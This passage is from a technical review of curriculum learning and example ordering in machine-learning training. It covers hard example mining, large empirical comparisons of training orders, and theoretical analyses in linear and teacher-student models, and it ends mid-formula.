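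Hard example mining, unlike easy-first training, trains on the examples with the highest loss. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, applied it to networks that find objects in photographs. These networks examine about 2,000 candidate regions per image, and background regions may outnumber objects by 70 to 1. At each step, the method computes the loss on every region of two images, drops regions that largely overlap a higher-loss one, and trains on the 128 highest-loss regions that remain. In one network, this raised mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detection, by 2.4 points over the usual rules for picking regions. The method also did not need a fixed ratio of objects to background, because if training includes too few regions of one kind, the loss on that kind rises until the method selects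 it.

An example may have a high loss because the model has not learned it yet, or because its label is wrong. Extra training on it helps in the first case and hurts in the second. In object detection, most low-loss regions are background that the network already recognises, so skipping them does little harm. Later work on linear models formally distinguished, in a related way, between an example's difficulty for the ideal model and its difficulty for the current one. Shrivastava and colleagues note that for support vector machines, which are classifiers with a convex loss, a form of hard example mining provably reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset.

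### A test with 25,000 image classifiers

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, ran the largest comparison of training orders, with more than 25,000 models on four sets of images. They first checked whether the same images count as easy across different networks and measures of difficulty. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, networks learned the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in a similar order, especially when their architectures were alike. Difficulty scores also agreed closely, whether they were based on a network's loss, on when it learned an image, or on how reliably networks trained without that image classified it correctly. The exception was the loss of a single network late in training, when it had probably memorised the images.

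For the main experiment they used the score from networks that had not seen the image. A schedule fixed how much of the sorted dataset was available at each step. They tried 180 schedules, combining six shapes, six lengths of time to reach the full dataset, and five starting amounts of data. They ran each schedule with the easiest images first, with the hardest first, and in random order, where the available data still grew.

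On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the usual 100 epochs of training, many of these schedules beat the average ordinary run. But the best of 180 noisy results will usually beat an average even if no schedule has any effect. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary networks, put them in 180 groups of three, and took the best group as their baseline. No schedule or order was significantly better than this baseline. The three orders performed about equally well, and the best average on CIFAR-10 came from random order.

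Easy-first order did beat ordinary training in two other conditions, one of which was short training. It still gave no gain with 50 epochs, but it beat ordinary training with 5 epochs, and by a larger margin with a single epoch. Hard-first order did not help. With a single epoch, random order with a growing dataset also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of images rather than from their difficulty.

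The other condition was label noise. Wu and colleagues shuffled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100 and recomputed the difficulty scores. Easy-first order did much better than the other orders at every noise level. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules effectively filtered out the mislabeled images, and the order of the remaining images may have mattered little.

The same results held on FOOD101, which has 75,000 training photographs of food, and easy-first order also performed best on a larger food dataset with noisy labels. All four datasets contain images to classify, and the method fixes every score before training starts. Wu and colleagues caution against applying the results to very different tasks.

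### Matching the amount of training

Wu and colleagues gave every schedule the same number of training steps. Many studies instead count epochs, and an epoch on a third of the data has a third as many steps as a full epoch. A curriculum that starts with a small subset therefore finishes sooner, whether or not its order helps. To isolate the effect of order, a study needs a baseline that trains on randomly ordered data for the same number of steps.

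Hamdan, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Curriculum Learning for Document Understanding*, ran this check on two models that extract information from scanned forms (the FUNSD dataset) and receipts (CORD). BERT reads only the text, while LayoutLMv3 also uses the image and the position of each word. Their schedule used 33% of the data for three epochs, 67% for four and all of it for three, equivalent to 6.67 full epochs. They compared it with ordinary training for 10 epochs and for 7. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

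| Dataset | Model | 10 full epochs | 7 full epochs | Growing dataset (6.67 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD | BERT | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.543 |
| FUNSD | LayoutLMv3 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| CORD | BERT | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| CORD | LayoutLMv3 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.953 |

The schedule cut training time by a third, as expected from its smaller number of steps. Only BERT on FUNSD did significantly better with the schedule than with 7 full epochs (p = 0.022), and it still did worse than with 10. That result comes from three random seeds and would not remain significant after a standard correction for the four such comparisons. Hamdan and colleagues drew each subset at random rather than by difficulty, so their experiment tests the effect of a growing dataset, much like the random-order runs of Wu and colleagues.

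### Language models since 2025

Wu and colleagues chose short training and noisy labels partly to imitate the pretraining of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of uneven text, most of it used only once or a few times. They described the training of T5 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) as using curricula, but they meant that the developers sampled some text sources more heavily than others, which need not put easy text first.

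*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tries to separate the effect of choosing text from the effect of ordering it. It takes three curricula, based on vocabulary diversity, text length and how well the text compresses, in which the model peaked early and then got worse. For each, a new model trained on only the text used before the peak, in shuffled order. It beat a model trained on the full data in random order, so leaving out the most difficult text helped. Training on the same text in curriculum order did better still. This is a suitable control, but the paper chose these curricula because they had peaked early and compared each at its best point, and both choices may favour the ordered versions.

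*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models built for studying training, in random order and with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, and the curricula only changed how long they spent in each phase and what text they saw there. In smaller models, random order gave noisier gradients and less stable behaviour late in training, but the gaps narrowed in larger models. Because the text sources differ in difficulty, sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order.

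The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, has drawn attention to small datasets as a place to look for gains from order. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by influence, an estimate of how much training on each one affects the model's predictions. Its best curricula beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa models and 4.62 for Llama models. Recent experiments with hand-made curricula had been less promising. These are the largest gains among the recent language-model results, but they are also the best of several combinations of curriculum and dataset, the kind of selection that Wu and colleagues' baseline corrects for. High-influence examples tended to be easy by the usual measures. The paper suggests that the gains may come from the dynamics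 of training and not from any resemblance to how children learn.

Results are weaker for fine-tuning, where a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a language model learned to write code for neural networks in five steps of rising difficulty. At three steps, the best score from random order was statistically indistinguishable from the curriculum's. The curriculum clearly won at one step, scoring 0.322 against 0.258, but the model produced only 15 networks per epoch, so one more working network could account for most of that gap. Random order was less stable. In one epoch none of its 15 networks worked, which never happened with the curriculum. A developer who can test every epoch and keep the best one would therefore gain little from the curriculum, but it might help more when training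 has to stop at a fixed point.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Across these experiments, easy-first order helps most when the learner has few training steps, many wrong labels or little capacity. With clean data and long training, it rarely does better than random order. This fits the argument that only a limited learner can gain from reordering. A gain in a small experiment may therefore disappear in a larger one, as the stability gaps between Pythia models did.

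Experiments conflict on whether order adds anything once the choice of data is fixed. Filtering explains most of the gain in Wu and colleagues' noisy-label runs, while *Beyond Random Sampling* finds an additional gain from order. Experiments might miss such a gain, according to *The Order Is The Message*, because researchers usually shuffle the data within each stage of a curriculum. The paper argues that shuffling cancels the effects of order, which build up only if the sequence stays fixed. It reports that a fixed, structured order removed the long delay between memorising and generalising that networks show on certain small tasks. That order did not run from easy to hard, so the result does not support the usual kind of curriculum.

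Experiments also conflict on whether easy or hard examples should come first. Hard-first order never beat random order in Wu and colleagues' main tests. But training on hard examples improved object detection, and some automatic methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed produced a hard-to-easy order. In a controlled set of artificial tasks, Shin and Alvarez-Melis found that no single curriculum was best across tasks, measures of difficulty and training budgets.

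The most striking gains come from tasks where ordinary training gives the learner almost no signal. In reinforcement learning with rare rewards, an agent that starts on the final task may never earn a reward, and Wang and colleagues cite cases in which agents solved such tasks only with a curriculum. Rohde and Plaut's one positive result came from a milder version of this problem, in which a long stretch of uninformative words separated a noun from its verb.

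## Easy examples first in linear models

In the experiments with shuffled labels, easy-first order helped largely because it kept mislabeled images out of training. The first proofs about curricula and gradient descent give a similar explanation for linear models. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, 2018) proved that easy examples speed up linear regression. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018; journal version 2020) extended the result to a classifier. Both losses are convex, so the proofs are about how fast the model learns, not which solution it reaches.

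### Two scores for difficulty

Bengio and colleagues did not define "easy." Weinshall and Amir define an example's ideal difficulty as the loss of the best possible model on it, which stays the same throughout training. They define its local difficulty as the loss of the learner's current model on it, which can change at every step.

For linear regression, Weinshall and Amir measure an example's difficulty by the size of the prediction error. The ideal difficulty Ψ is the best model's error, and the local difficulty Υ is the current model's error. If the label is 7, the best model predicts 5 and the current model predicts 6, then Ψ is 2 and Υ is 1.

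Computing the ideal score requires the best model, which is what training is supposed to find. Weinshall and colleagues acknowledge that such a ranking is rarely available, so they instead rank examples using a stronger network trained earlier on another task. With this ranking, a smaller image classifier learned faster at the start of training, and sometimes ended up more accurate when the task was hard or the network was small. Wu and colleagues later also used scores from other trained networks, but found no gain with clean labels and ordinary training times.

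### The progress of a single step

A linear model predicts x·w, the sum of the input's features x weighted by the parameters w, and its loss on a label y is (x·w − y)². Four quantities determine how much one training step helps:

- λ is the distance between the current parameters and the best ones.
- r is the length of the input x.
- θ is the angle between x and the line from the current parameters to the best ones (not the parameters, as in earlier formulas).
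- η is the step size.

Let g be the gap between the current model's prediction and the best model's. Its square is r²λ²cos²θ. The label lies Ψ above or below the best model's prediction, so the current model's error is g − Ψ or g + Ψ. Working through one gradient step, the squared distance λ² falls by

4ηg(g ∓ Ψ) − 4η²r²(g ∓ Ψ)².

Weinshall and colleagues assume that for every input the label is equally likely to be too high or too low. Averaging over the two cases cancels every term that contains Ψ only once. The expected progress is then

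Δ(Ψ) = 4[ηλ²E(r²cos²θ) − η²λ²E(r⁴cos²θ) − η²Ψ²E(r²)],

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is the gain from moving towards the best model, the second is the cost of overshooting, and the third is the cost of the error in the label. Since Ψ appears only in the third term, progress always falls as difficulty rises. (The abstract of the 2018 conference paper has this the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof are clear.) The label errors push the parameters one way as often as the other, so on average they move them nowhere. They still scatter the parameters, which increases the expected squared distance. Difficulty therefore acts only as noise.

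Take inputs of length 1 that point in random directions in ten dimensions, so that r = 1 and E(cos²θ) = 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the expected progress is 0.036λ² − 0.04Ψ²:

| Ideal difficulty Ψ | Progress at distance λ = 1 | Progress at distance λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | −0.001 |
| 1 | −0.004 | −0.031 |

Difficulty reduces progress by the same amount at both distances, but at half the distance the gain is only a quarter as large. An example with a difficulty of 0.5 therefore helps at first and hurts slightly later. With smaller steps, difficulty matters much less. At a distance of 1 and a step size of 0.01, progress is 0.0040 for an example with Ψ = 0 and 0.0036 for one with Ψ = 1.

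The theorem also shows that, if the step size is small enough, the learner progresses faster when it is further from the best model. Weinshall and colleagues take this to predict fast learning at the start of a curriculum, which they observed in their networks. But the same holds for hard examples, and the formula gives easy examples the same advantage over hard ones at every distance.

The proof also assumes that easy and hard examples have the same kinds of inputs and differ only in how far their labels are from the best model's predictions. It therefore does not cover examples that are hard because they are long, rare or complicated.

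### Examples the learner currently gets wrong

The second theorem compares examples with the same ideal difficulty. If the step is small and the inputs meet a condition on their spread, examples with higher current loss bring more progress.

When the labels are exact, the current error Υ equals the gap g, and progress is 4η(1 − ηr²)Υ². The learner therefore gains almost nothing from examples it already gets right. With the numbers above, progress is 0.36Υ², so an example with an error of 0.5 brings 25 times as much progress as one with an error of 0.1.

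For noisy labels and evenly spread inputs, Weinshall and Amir derive progress proportional to Ψ² + Υ². Their derivation reuses the cancellation from the first theorem. That cancellation fails once the current loss is fixed, because the current loss depends on which side of the best prediction the label falls. Without the cancellation, progress is proportional to Υ² alone, so their conclusion still holds in this case.

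The formula for a single step also shows how wrong labels can slow training that favors high-loss examples. Suppose the current model has an error of 1 on each of two examples. The first has an exact label, so the error comes entirely from the model. On the second, the current model agrees with the best model, but the label is off by 1. With a step size of 0.1 and inputs of length 1, a step on the first example reduces the squared distance to the best model by 0.36, and a step on the second increases it by 0.04. Weinshall and Amir prove that close to the best model, where nearly all the remaining loss is noise, expected progress falls as current loss rises.

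The two theorems explain how easy-first training and hard example mining can both work. Ideally, a learner would train on examples that it currently gets wrong but that are easy for the best model. In practice, it can measure only its current loss. Weinshall and Amir expect self-paced learning, which favours low-loss examples, to do better when many labels are wrong, and hard example mining to do better when current loss has little to do with how hard an example is for the best model. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) likewise concludes that either strategy can help if the examples it favours tend to be easy for the best model.

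The result for classifiers is weaker. Weinshall and Amir study the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin and grows linearly otherwise. They measure progress by the angle between the current and the best parameters. When the angle is below 90°, they prove that progress falls with ideal difficulty only for examples whose difficulty exceeds one minus the cosine of the angle. At 80°, which is typical of early training, this threshold is 0.83. The best model misclassifies every example with a difficulty above 1, so among the examples it classifies correctly, the result covers only those with difficulties between 0.83 and 1. They also construct data on which, below the threshold, harder examples bring more progress. The second theorem carries over more fully. For a small step and any angle up to 90°, a higher current loss means at least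 as much progress.

### From one step to a whole sequence

These theorems say which example is best for the next step, which is a different question from which order is best overall. The formula for one step can be applied repeatedly to find out. In the ten-dimensional example, each step changes the expected squared distance from λ² to 0.964λ² + 0.04Ψ². Suppose the learner starts at a squared distance of 1 and uses 100 examples once each, half with Ψ = 0 and half with Ψ = 1. The expected squared distance at the end is:

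| Order | Final squared distance |
|---|---|
| Easy examples first | 0.96 |
| Random order | 0.57 |
| Hard examples first | 0.17 |
| Only the 50 easy examples | 0.16 |

Easy-first order is the worst of the four. Each step shrinks the error left by earlier steps, so noise does the least damage when it comes early. Leaving out the hard examples altogether works best here. The first theorem therefore supports filtering out noisy data, but not putting it at the end.

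The result can change if the step size shrinks during training. *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD* (2014) shows that whether clean or noisy data should come first depends on the learning rate. Suppose step t has size c/t and the loss has curvature of at least μ. Noise from step t then contributes to the final squared error roughly in proportion to t^(2cμ − 2). If c is greater than 1/μ, late noise adds more error, so the noisy data should come first. If c is smaller, early noise adds more error because the later steps are too small to correct it, so the clean data should come first.

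*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about a whole two-stage curriculum, assuming smooth, strongly convex losses. Under this assumption, gradient descent starting at distance D from the minimum needs roughly Cκ log(D/ε) steps to get within ε of it. Here C is a constant and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, which is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

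In the curriculum, the learner first trains on an easier loss with condition number κₑ until it is within εₑ of that loss's minimum. It then switches to the target loss. If the two minima are δ apart, the second stage starts at most εₑ + δ from its goal. By this estimate, the curriculum saves steps when

κₑ log(Dₑ/εₑ) < κ log(D/(εₑ + δ)),

where Dₑ is the initial distance to the easier minimum. The left side is the cost of the first stage, and the right side is what it saves in the second.

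This inequality can fail even when κₑ is below κ and δ is much smaller than D − εₑ, although Yang and colleagues claim that it always holds under those conditions. If both initial distances are 1, δ = 0.1 and εₑ = 0.01, the inequality becomes 4.61κₑ < 2.21κ, so κₑ has to be below about 0.48κ. If κₑ is instead 0.8κ and the final tolerance is 0.001, the curriculum takes about 21% more steps than training on the target alone. A curriculum can save steps in this setting, but only if the easier loss is sufficiently easy and the learner does not spend too long on it. These step counts are estimates built from upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove that the learner takes fewer steps.

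Yang and colleagues also argue that a curriculum saves steps only if its tasks have different minima, which would make some forgetting of the easier tasks unavoidable, but their own estimate contradicts this. If the minima coincide, δ is 0 and the two initial distances are equal, so the curriculum saves steps whenever κₑ is below κ, and the learner has nothing to forget. They fine-tuned three language models, whose losses are not convex, on mathematics problems in order of difficulty. They measured accuracy and forgetting but not the number of steps, so the experiments do not test the theorem.

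### Orders that balance the gradients

Research on permutation-based SGD, which uses every example once per epoch, explains more about which orders converge quickly. Each example's gradient differs from the average gradient over the dataset, and these deviations add up to nearly zero over an epoch if the parameters barely move. *GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) builds on an earlier result that training converges faster when the order is balanced, meaning that the running total of the deviations stays small throughout the epoch.

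Suppose four examples have deviations of +1, +1, −1 and −1. In that order, the running total reaches 2, but if the signs alternate, it never exceeds 1. GraB finds orders that keep the running total small without storing all the gradients. It adds or subtracts each deviation in turn, whichever keeps the signed total small. The next epoch begins with the examples it added, in their original order, and ends with the ones it subtracted, in reverse. Here it adds the first and third and subtracts the second and fourth, so the new order is first, third, fourth, second, and the running total stays between −1 and 1.

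For smooth non-convex losses, Lu and colleagues prove that after T steps on n examples the error of their method shrinks as T<sup>−2/3</sup>, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>−2/3</sup> for a new random order each epoch. With a million examples, the factor n<sup>1/3</sup> is 100, though these are bounds, not measured speeds. The simpler method of always choosing the example that keeps the running total smallest has no such guarantee. Lu and colleagues give a set of two-dimensional vectors for which the total grows in proportion to n under this method but stays near √n under a random order.

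Rajput and colleagues show why no order can remove the error completely. Their simplest example has two losses, x²/2 − x + y and y²/2 − y + x, whose average has its minimum at x = y = 0. A learner that starts there with a step size of 0.1 ends the epoch 0.01 away, whichever loss comes first. In one dimension, by contrast, some sequence of orders leads from a suitable starting point exactly to the minimum. That sequence works from any start, because two learners that follow it from different starting points approach each other exponentially fast.

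*A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) defines an "order error" for any sequence of orders and links a smaller error to faster convergence. *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (2025) proves that a well-designed order can beat drawing every example independently at random even with few passes through the data, whereas random reshuffling cannot.

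Lu and colleagues distinguish their aim, minimising the loss on a fixed dataset, from that of curriculum learning. The two aims can conflict. If easy examples tend to pull the parameters in a different direction from hard ones, sorting by difficulty makes the running total drift for half an epoch, which GraB tries to prevent.

### Choosing tasks and putting them in order

Pentina, Sharmanska and Lampert (2014), in *Curriculum Learning of Multiple Tasks*, prove a bound on average error that depends on the order in which whole tasks are learned. Their learner trains a separate linear classifier for each task and penalises its distance from the previous task's classifier. One term in the bound measures how well each classifier fits its training data, and another measures the squared distance between consecutive classifiers. The bound holds for all orders at once, so the learner can choose an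 order after seeing the data without losing the guarantee. Finding the best order would mean comparing all of them, so Pentina and colleagues choose one task at a time, always taking the one with the smallest sum of the two terms. This favours tasks that are easy and similar to the last one.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything in Pentina and colleagues' experiments. With five tasks of 42 training images each and 95% confidence, the terms that do not depend on the order allow an error of 72%, which is worse than guessing. The rule drawn from the bound still beat random order for all eight animals they tested, with each animal's photographs split into five tasks by how easily people recognised the animal. The human easy-to-hard order was no better than random, or worse, for seals and hippopotamuses, where the photographs hardest for people were the easiest for the classifier.

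Similarity mattered much more than easiness. Using only the similarity term gave the same error as the full rule for six of the eight animals and was at most 0.11 percentage points worse for the other two. Using only the easiness term was worse for all eight. Forcing unrelated tasks into one sequence can increase error. On ten tasks about the properties of shoes, a single sequence had an error of 10.96%, compared with 10.34% for learning each task separately and 9.95% for several short sequences of related tasks.

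Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study the opposite rule, which makes each task as different as possible from the one before. They train a single model on tasks that one set of parameters can fit perfectly, and measure its average loss on all of them. In their experiments, this rule converged faster than random order. But they also prove that it can fail catastrophically if the learner sees each task only once, while the loss under random order is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as 1/√k after k tasks. If the rule can repeat tasks, its loss is also guaranteed to shrink, but the guaranteed rate is slower. Similar tasks help Pentina and colleagues' learner because each classifier has to do well only on its own task, whereas a single model that has to do well on every task can gain more from a task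 that differs from the last.

Some of the benefit of a curriculum has nothing to do with order. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning*, consider a learner that always finds the best fit to all its data, whatever the order. A curriculum is then only a decision about how many examples to take from each task. The learner wants to do well on one target task, and it has N examples to spend on linear regression tasks with d parameters each. Task t has noise variance σₜ², and its parameters are at most Qₜ away from the target's. Even if the learner knows these distances, its worst-case error is at least a constant times the smallest value of

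Qₜ² + dσₜ²/N

over all tasks. Spending every example on the task with the smallest value achieves the same rate. No mixture of tasks can therefore beat the best single task by more than a constant factor.

Suppose d is 100 and the target has a noise variance of 1. With 1,000 examples of the target, the formula gives 0.1. With the same number of examples, a source task with a noise variance of 0.1 and a squared distance of 0.02 from the target gives 0.03, so it is the better choice. With 10,000 examples, the target is better, at 0.01 against 0.021 for the source task. An easier task helps when data are scarce, but its difference from the target limits how accurate the learner can become by training on it.

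A learner that does not know the distances needs some examples of the target to find out which source tasks resemble it. Xu and Tewari prove that this can add an unavoidable error of about σ² log(T)/N, where σ² is the target's noise variance, T is the number of tasks and N is the number of examples. In the case with 1,000 examples, if one of ten tasks is identical to the target and has little noise, the added error is about 0.0023, far below the error of 0.1 from learning the target alone. *Statistical curriculum learning* (2024) presents an algorithm that eliminates tasks and achieves an oracle risk, the error of a learner with advance knowledge.

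Xu and Tewari also analyse a common practical rule, which always picks the task whose next example most reduces the target loss. If the learner knows that reduction exactly, the rule matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. In practice, the learner has to estimate the reduction from samples, and Xu and Tewari leave open how well the rule works in that case.

In their other setting, every task's parameters are combinations of k shared directions, where k is much smaller than d. A learner that has found these directions needs to estimate only k numbers for a new task instead of d. The best curriculum then covers all the directions, whether its tasks are easy or hard. Giving every task the same number of samples can fail, for example when most tasks are copies of one another. Xu and Tewari give a method that finds a diverse set of tasks as it learns, with a penalty that shrinks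 as 1/√N. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) does use difficulty in this setting, treating tasks with less label noise as easier and learning them in groups sorted by noise.

Shared directions are the closest these linear theories come to reusing an earlier lesson, but no task depends on another. In Rivest and Sloan's tax example, the learner needed the earlier lines of the definition to find the later ones. Linear models have no equivalent, because a linear function of linear functions is itself linear, so the learner could fit it directly from the original features.

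## Exact learning curves for simple neural networks

Weinshall and Amir's theorems describe a single training step, and many other results about order are upper bounds that may be far from a real learner's performance. For a few small networks, methods from statistical physics predict the whole learning curve, so researchers can compare complete training orders and calculate the best one.

### Teachers, students and a few equations

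In a teacher-student model, researchers fix the weights of one network, the teacher, and use it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, trains on the labelled examples. Since the researchers know the teacher's weights, they can measure how far the student's weights are from them at any point in training.

If the number of inputs N is very large, a few averages are enough to describe training, without an equation for every weight. The student adds up N small random terms, and their sum follows a bell curve whose width depends only on the length of the student's weight vector. How often the student and teacher agree depends on the angle between their weight vectors. Each training step changes these lengths and angles by about 1/N, and the random parts of the changes average out over many steps. The lengths and angles, which physicists call order parameters, therefore follow a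 few deterministic equations.

The equations are exact only in the limit of infinitely many inputs N, but they are already accurate for large finite N. In *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024) simulated a student with 20,000 inputs, and its errors differed from the predicted ones by less than 1/√N, or about 0.007.

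### A task in which half the inputs are noise

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe applied this method to a curriculum in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*. They adapted the task from a small experiment by Bengio and colleagues. The one-layer teacher labels each example by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Half of its weights are zero, so half of the inputs don't affect the label.

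The relevant inputs have variance 1 in every example. The variance Δ of the irrelevant inputs defines an example's difficulty, and is 0 for easy examples and 1 for hard ones. The student starts with no information about which inputs are irrelevant. It trains on the easy examples first, on the hard examples first, or on a shuffled mixture of both.

Four numbers describe its progress, each divided by N. Q<sub>r</sub> and Q<sub>i</sub> are the squared lengths of the student's weights on the relevant and irrelevant inputs, T is the squared length of the teacher's weights, and R is the overlap (the dot product) between the student's relevant weights and the teacher's. The student's accuracy on new examples of difficulty Δ is

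1/2 + (1/π) arcsin( R / √(T(Q<sub>r</sub> + ΔQ<sub>i</sub>)) ).

A student whose relevant weights point almost the right way, with R/√(TQ<sub>r</sub>) = 0.9, classifies 86% of easy examples correctly. If its irrelevant weight vector is as long as its relevant one, it classifies only 72% of hard examples correctly, because the irrelevant inputs add noise to its sum.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input. In an easy example the irrelevant inputs are all zero, so their weights change only through weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Only hard examples can teach the student to ignore those inputs, but they also scatter the weights at random. In Weinshall and Amir's regression theorem, by contrast, a hard example had a noisy label and the learner did better without it.

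Saglietti and colleagues first let the student use each example once. They chose the learning rate, the size of the initial weights and the weight decay separately for each order. This was practical because solving the equations takes 2 milliseconds, whereas averaging 5,000 simulated runs takes 41 minutes. Easy-first order gave the best final accuracy, followed by random order and then hard-first. Easy-first order was also ahead throughout training in a typical run, but the differences in final accuracy were small, and the curriculum mainly made learning faster.

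The ranking of the three orders changes with the amount of data. Easy-first order beat random order for every combination of dataset size and number of easy examples that Saglietti and colleagues mapped. Hard-first order also beat random order for some of these combinations, and it was the best of the three when there were few examples in total and few easy ones. They suggest that hard data are sometimes so noisy that a student makes better use of the clean examples if they come last.

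Hard-first order also won when the initial weights were large (typical size about 1). Easy-first order then led only during the easy phase and fell behind both alternatives afterwards. When hard-first order wins in this model, the training settings are usually badly chosen, which may be one reason published comparisons disagree.

The benefit disappeared when every input was relevant. The psychologists Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer had found the same pattern in people learning to classify cartoon creatures. Easy-first training helped when 75% of the creatures' features were irrelevant, but not when all of them mattered.

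### Why training to convergence forgets the first phase

Most practical training uses each example many times, so Saglietti and colleagues also studied a student that trains on the easy examples until its loss stops falling, then does the same on the hard ones. Its loss is convex and, with weight decay, has a single minimum in each phase, so the student finishes exactly where it would have if it had trained only on the hard examples.

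Their repair is to add a term to the second phase's loss,

(γ₁₂/2) ‖W − W₁‖²,

where W₁ holds the weights from the end of the first phase and γ₁₂ sets the strength of the penalty. The term acts like an elastic band between the two solutions. Researchers use similar penalties to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. Suppose a single parameter θ has the loss ½θ² in the first phase and ½(θ − 1)² in the second. Without the penalty it ends at 1, and with γ₁₂ = 1 it ends at 0.5, the best value for the two losses together.

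When γ₁₂ and the weight decay were tuned at each dataset size, easy-first order nearly always gave the best accuracy on hard examples, followed by hard-first order and then ordinary training on shuffled data. The gains were larger than when the student used each example once. Since both orders beat shuffled training, some of the gain probably comes from separating the examples by difficulty, which gives the learner information that shuffled training doesn't use.

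The penalty helps most when few inputs are relevant and the share of easy examples roughly equals the share of relevant inputs. With too few easy examples, the student learns which inputs are relevant but estimates their weights poorly, and the penalty then keeps the weights close to those poor estimates in the second phase. With many easy examples, shuffled training already solves the task. When more than half of the inputs are relevant, splitting the data can hurt performance because neither phase has enough information.

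Saglietti and colleagues also tested the penalty on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs placed side by side. A one-layer network had to classify the left photograph, and higher contrast in the right one made the example harder. The curriculum with the penalty beat shuffled training, especially when a large share of the examples was easy. But the curriculum also had more chances to do well, because for each random seed they chose its model from 20 settings in the first phase and 15 in the second, compared with 12 for shuffled training.

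### Calculating the best schedule

Easy-first and hard-first are only two of the possible orders. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, searched for the best schedule in the same model with a method from control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle:

1. Guess a schedule and solve the equations forwards to the end of training.
2. Work backwards from the final error to find how much a small change in each order parameter, at each moment, would affect it.
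3. At each moment, choose the difficulty that most reduces the final error according to these sensitivities.
4. Repeat with the new schedule until it stops changing.

Half of the examples were easy, and the hard examples had irrelevant inputs of variance 2. With a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the best schedule was easy, then hard, then easy again. Training on hard examples first gave better alignment with the teacher, while training on easy examples first kept the irrelevant weights smaller. The mixed schedule balanced these two effects. With strong weight decay, which keeps the irrelevant weights small by itself, hard-first order was best.

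When Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate along with the difficulty, easy-to-hard order became best in every case they tried, and the final error was much lower than with any constant learning rate. The best learning rate rose at first, then declined gradually, and dropped sharply when the hard examples began. In the linear model with noisy data, the best order also depended on the learning rate. Comparing orders at one fixed learning rate may therefore give a different best order than tuning the learning rate for each one.

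Mignacco and Mori also trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on cluttered CIFAR-10 images, and the easy-hard-easy schedule beat both easy-first and hard-first order.

### Learning a new task without losing the old one

Mori and colleagues applied the same control method to a two-layer student that has learned one task and has limited time to learn another. Both tasks share the first layer, and each has its own output weights. If the student never returns to the old task, it learns the new one but forgets much of the old, most of all when the two tasks are moderately similar.

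In the best schedule, the student trains only on the new task until its error there roughly equals its error on the old one, and then alternates between the two. Shuffling the order within the second stage makes little difference, but mixing in the old task from the start gives a clearly worse result, even with the same total share of old examples.

Under this schedule, moderately similar tasks give the lowest error instead of the highest. Very different tasks share little, so the new one takes longer to learn and leaves less time for revision. Very similar tasks also cause a delay, because the output weights need longer to separate them. This time grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ) as the similarity γ approaches 1.

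The rule needs only an estimate of the error on each task, so Mori and colleagues could try it on real images. They built pairs of tasks from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs. Training on the new task alone worked best when it had few examples, and mixing in the old task worked best when it had many. The rule did about as well as the better method in both cases, without anyone having to choose between them. When the student had to learn both tasks from scratch, however, the best schedule was only marginally better than random mixing.

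Any optimal schedule must meet the condition given by Pontryagin's principle, but other schedules may meet it too, so Mori and colleagues cannot guarantee that theirs is optimal. Their tasks also do not differ in difficulty, so we cannot tell from their schedule whether an easy task should come first.

### The order of many tasks

If the student learns several tasks once each and never returns to them, only their order is left to choose. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived a formula for the final error of a linear network in this setting. A few hidden factors generate the inputs and the correct outputs of each task, and the network trains on each task to convergence. When there are many more inputs than hidden factors, the average total error over all tasks approaches

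‖C<sub>out</sub><sup>1/2</sup> (I − (I + U)<sup>−1</sup>C<sub>in</sub>)‖²,

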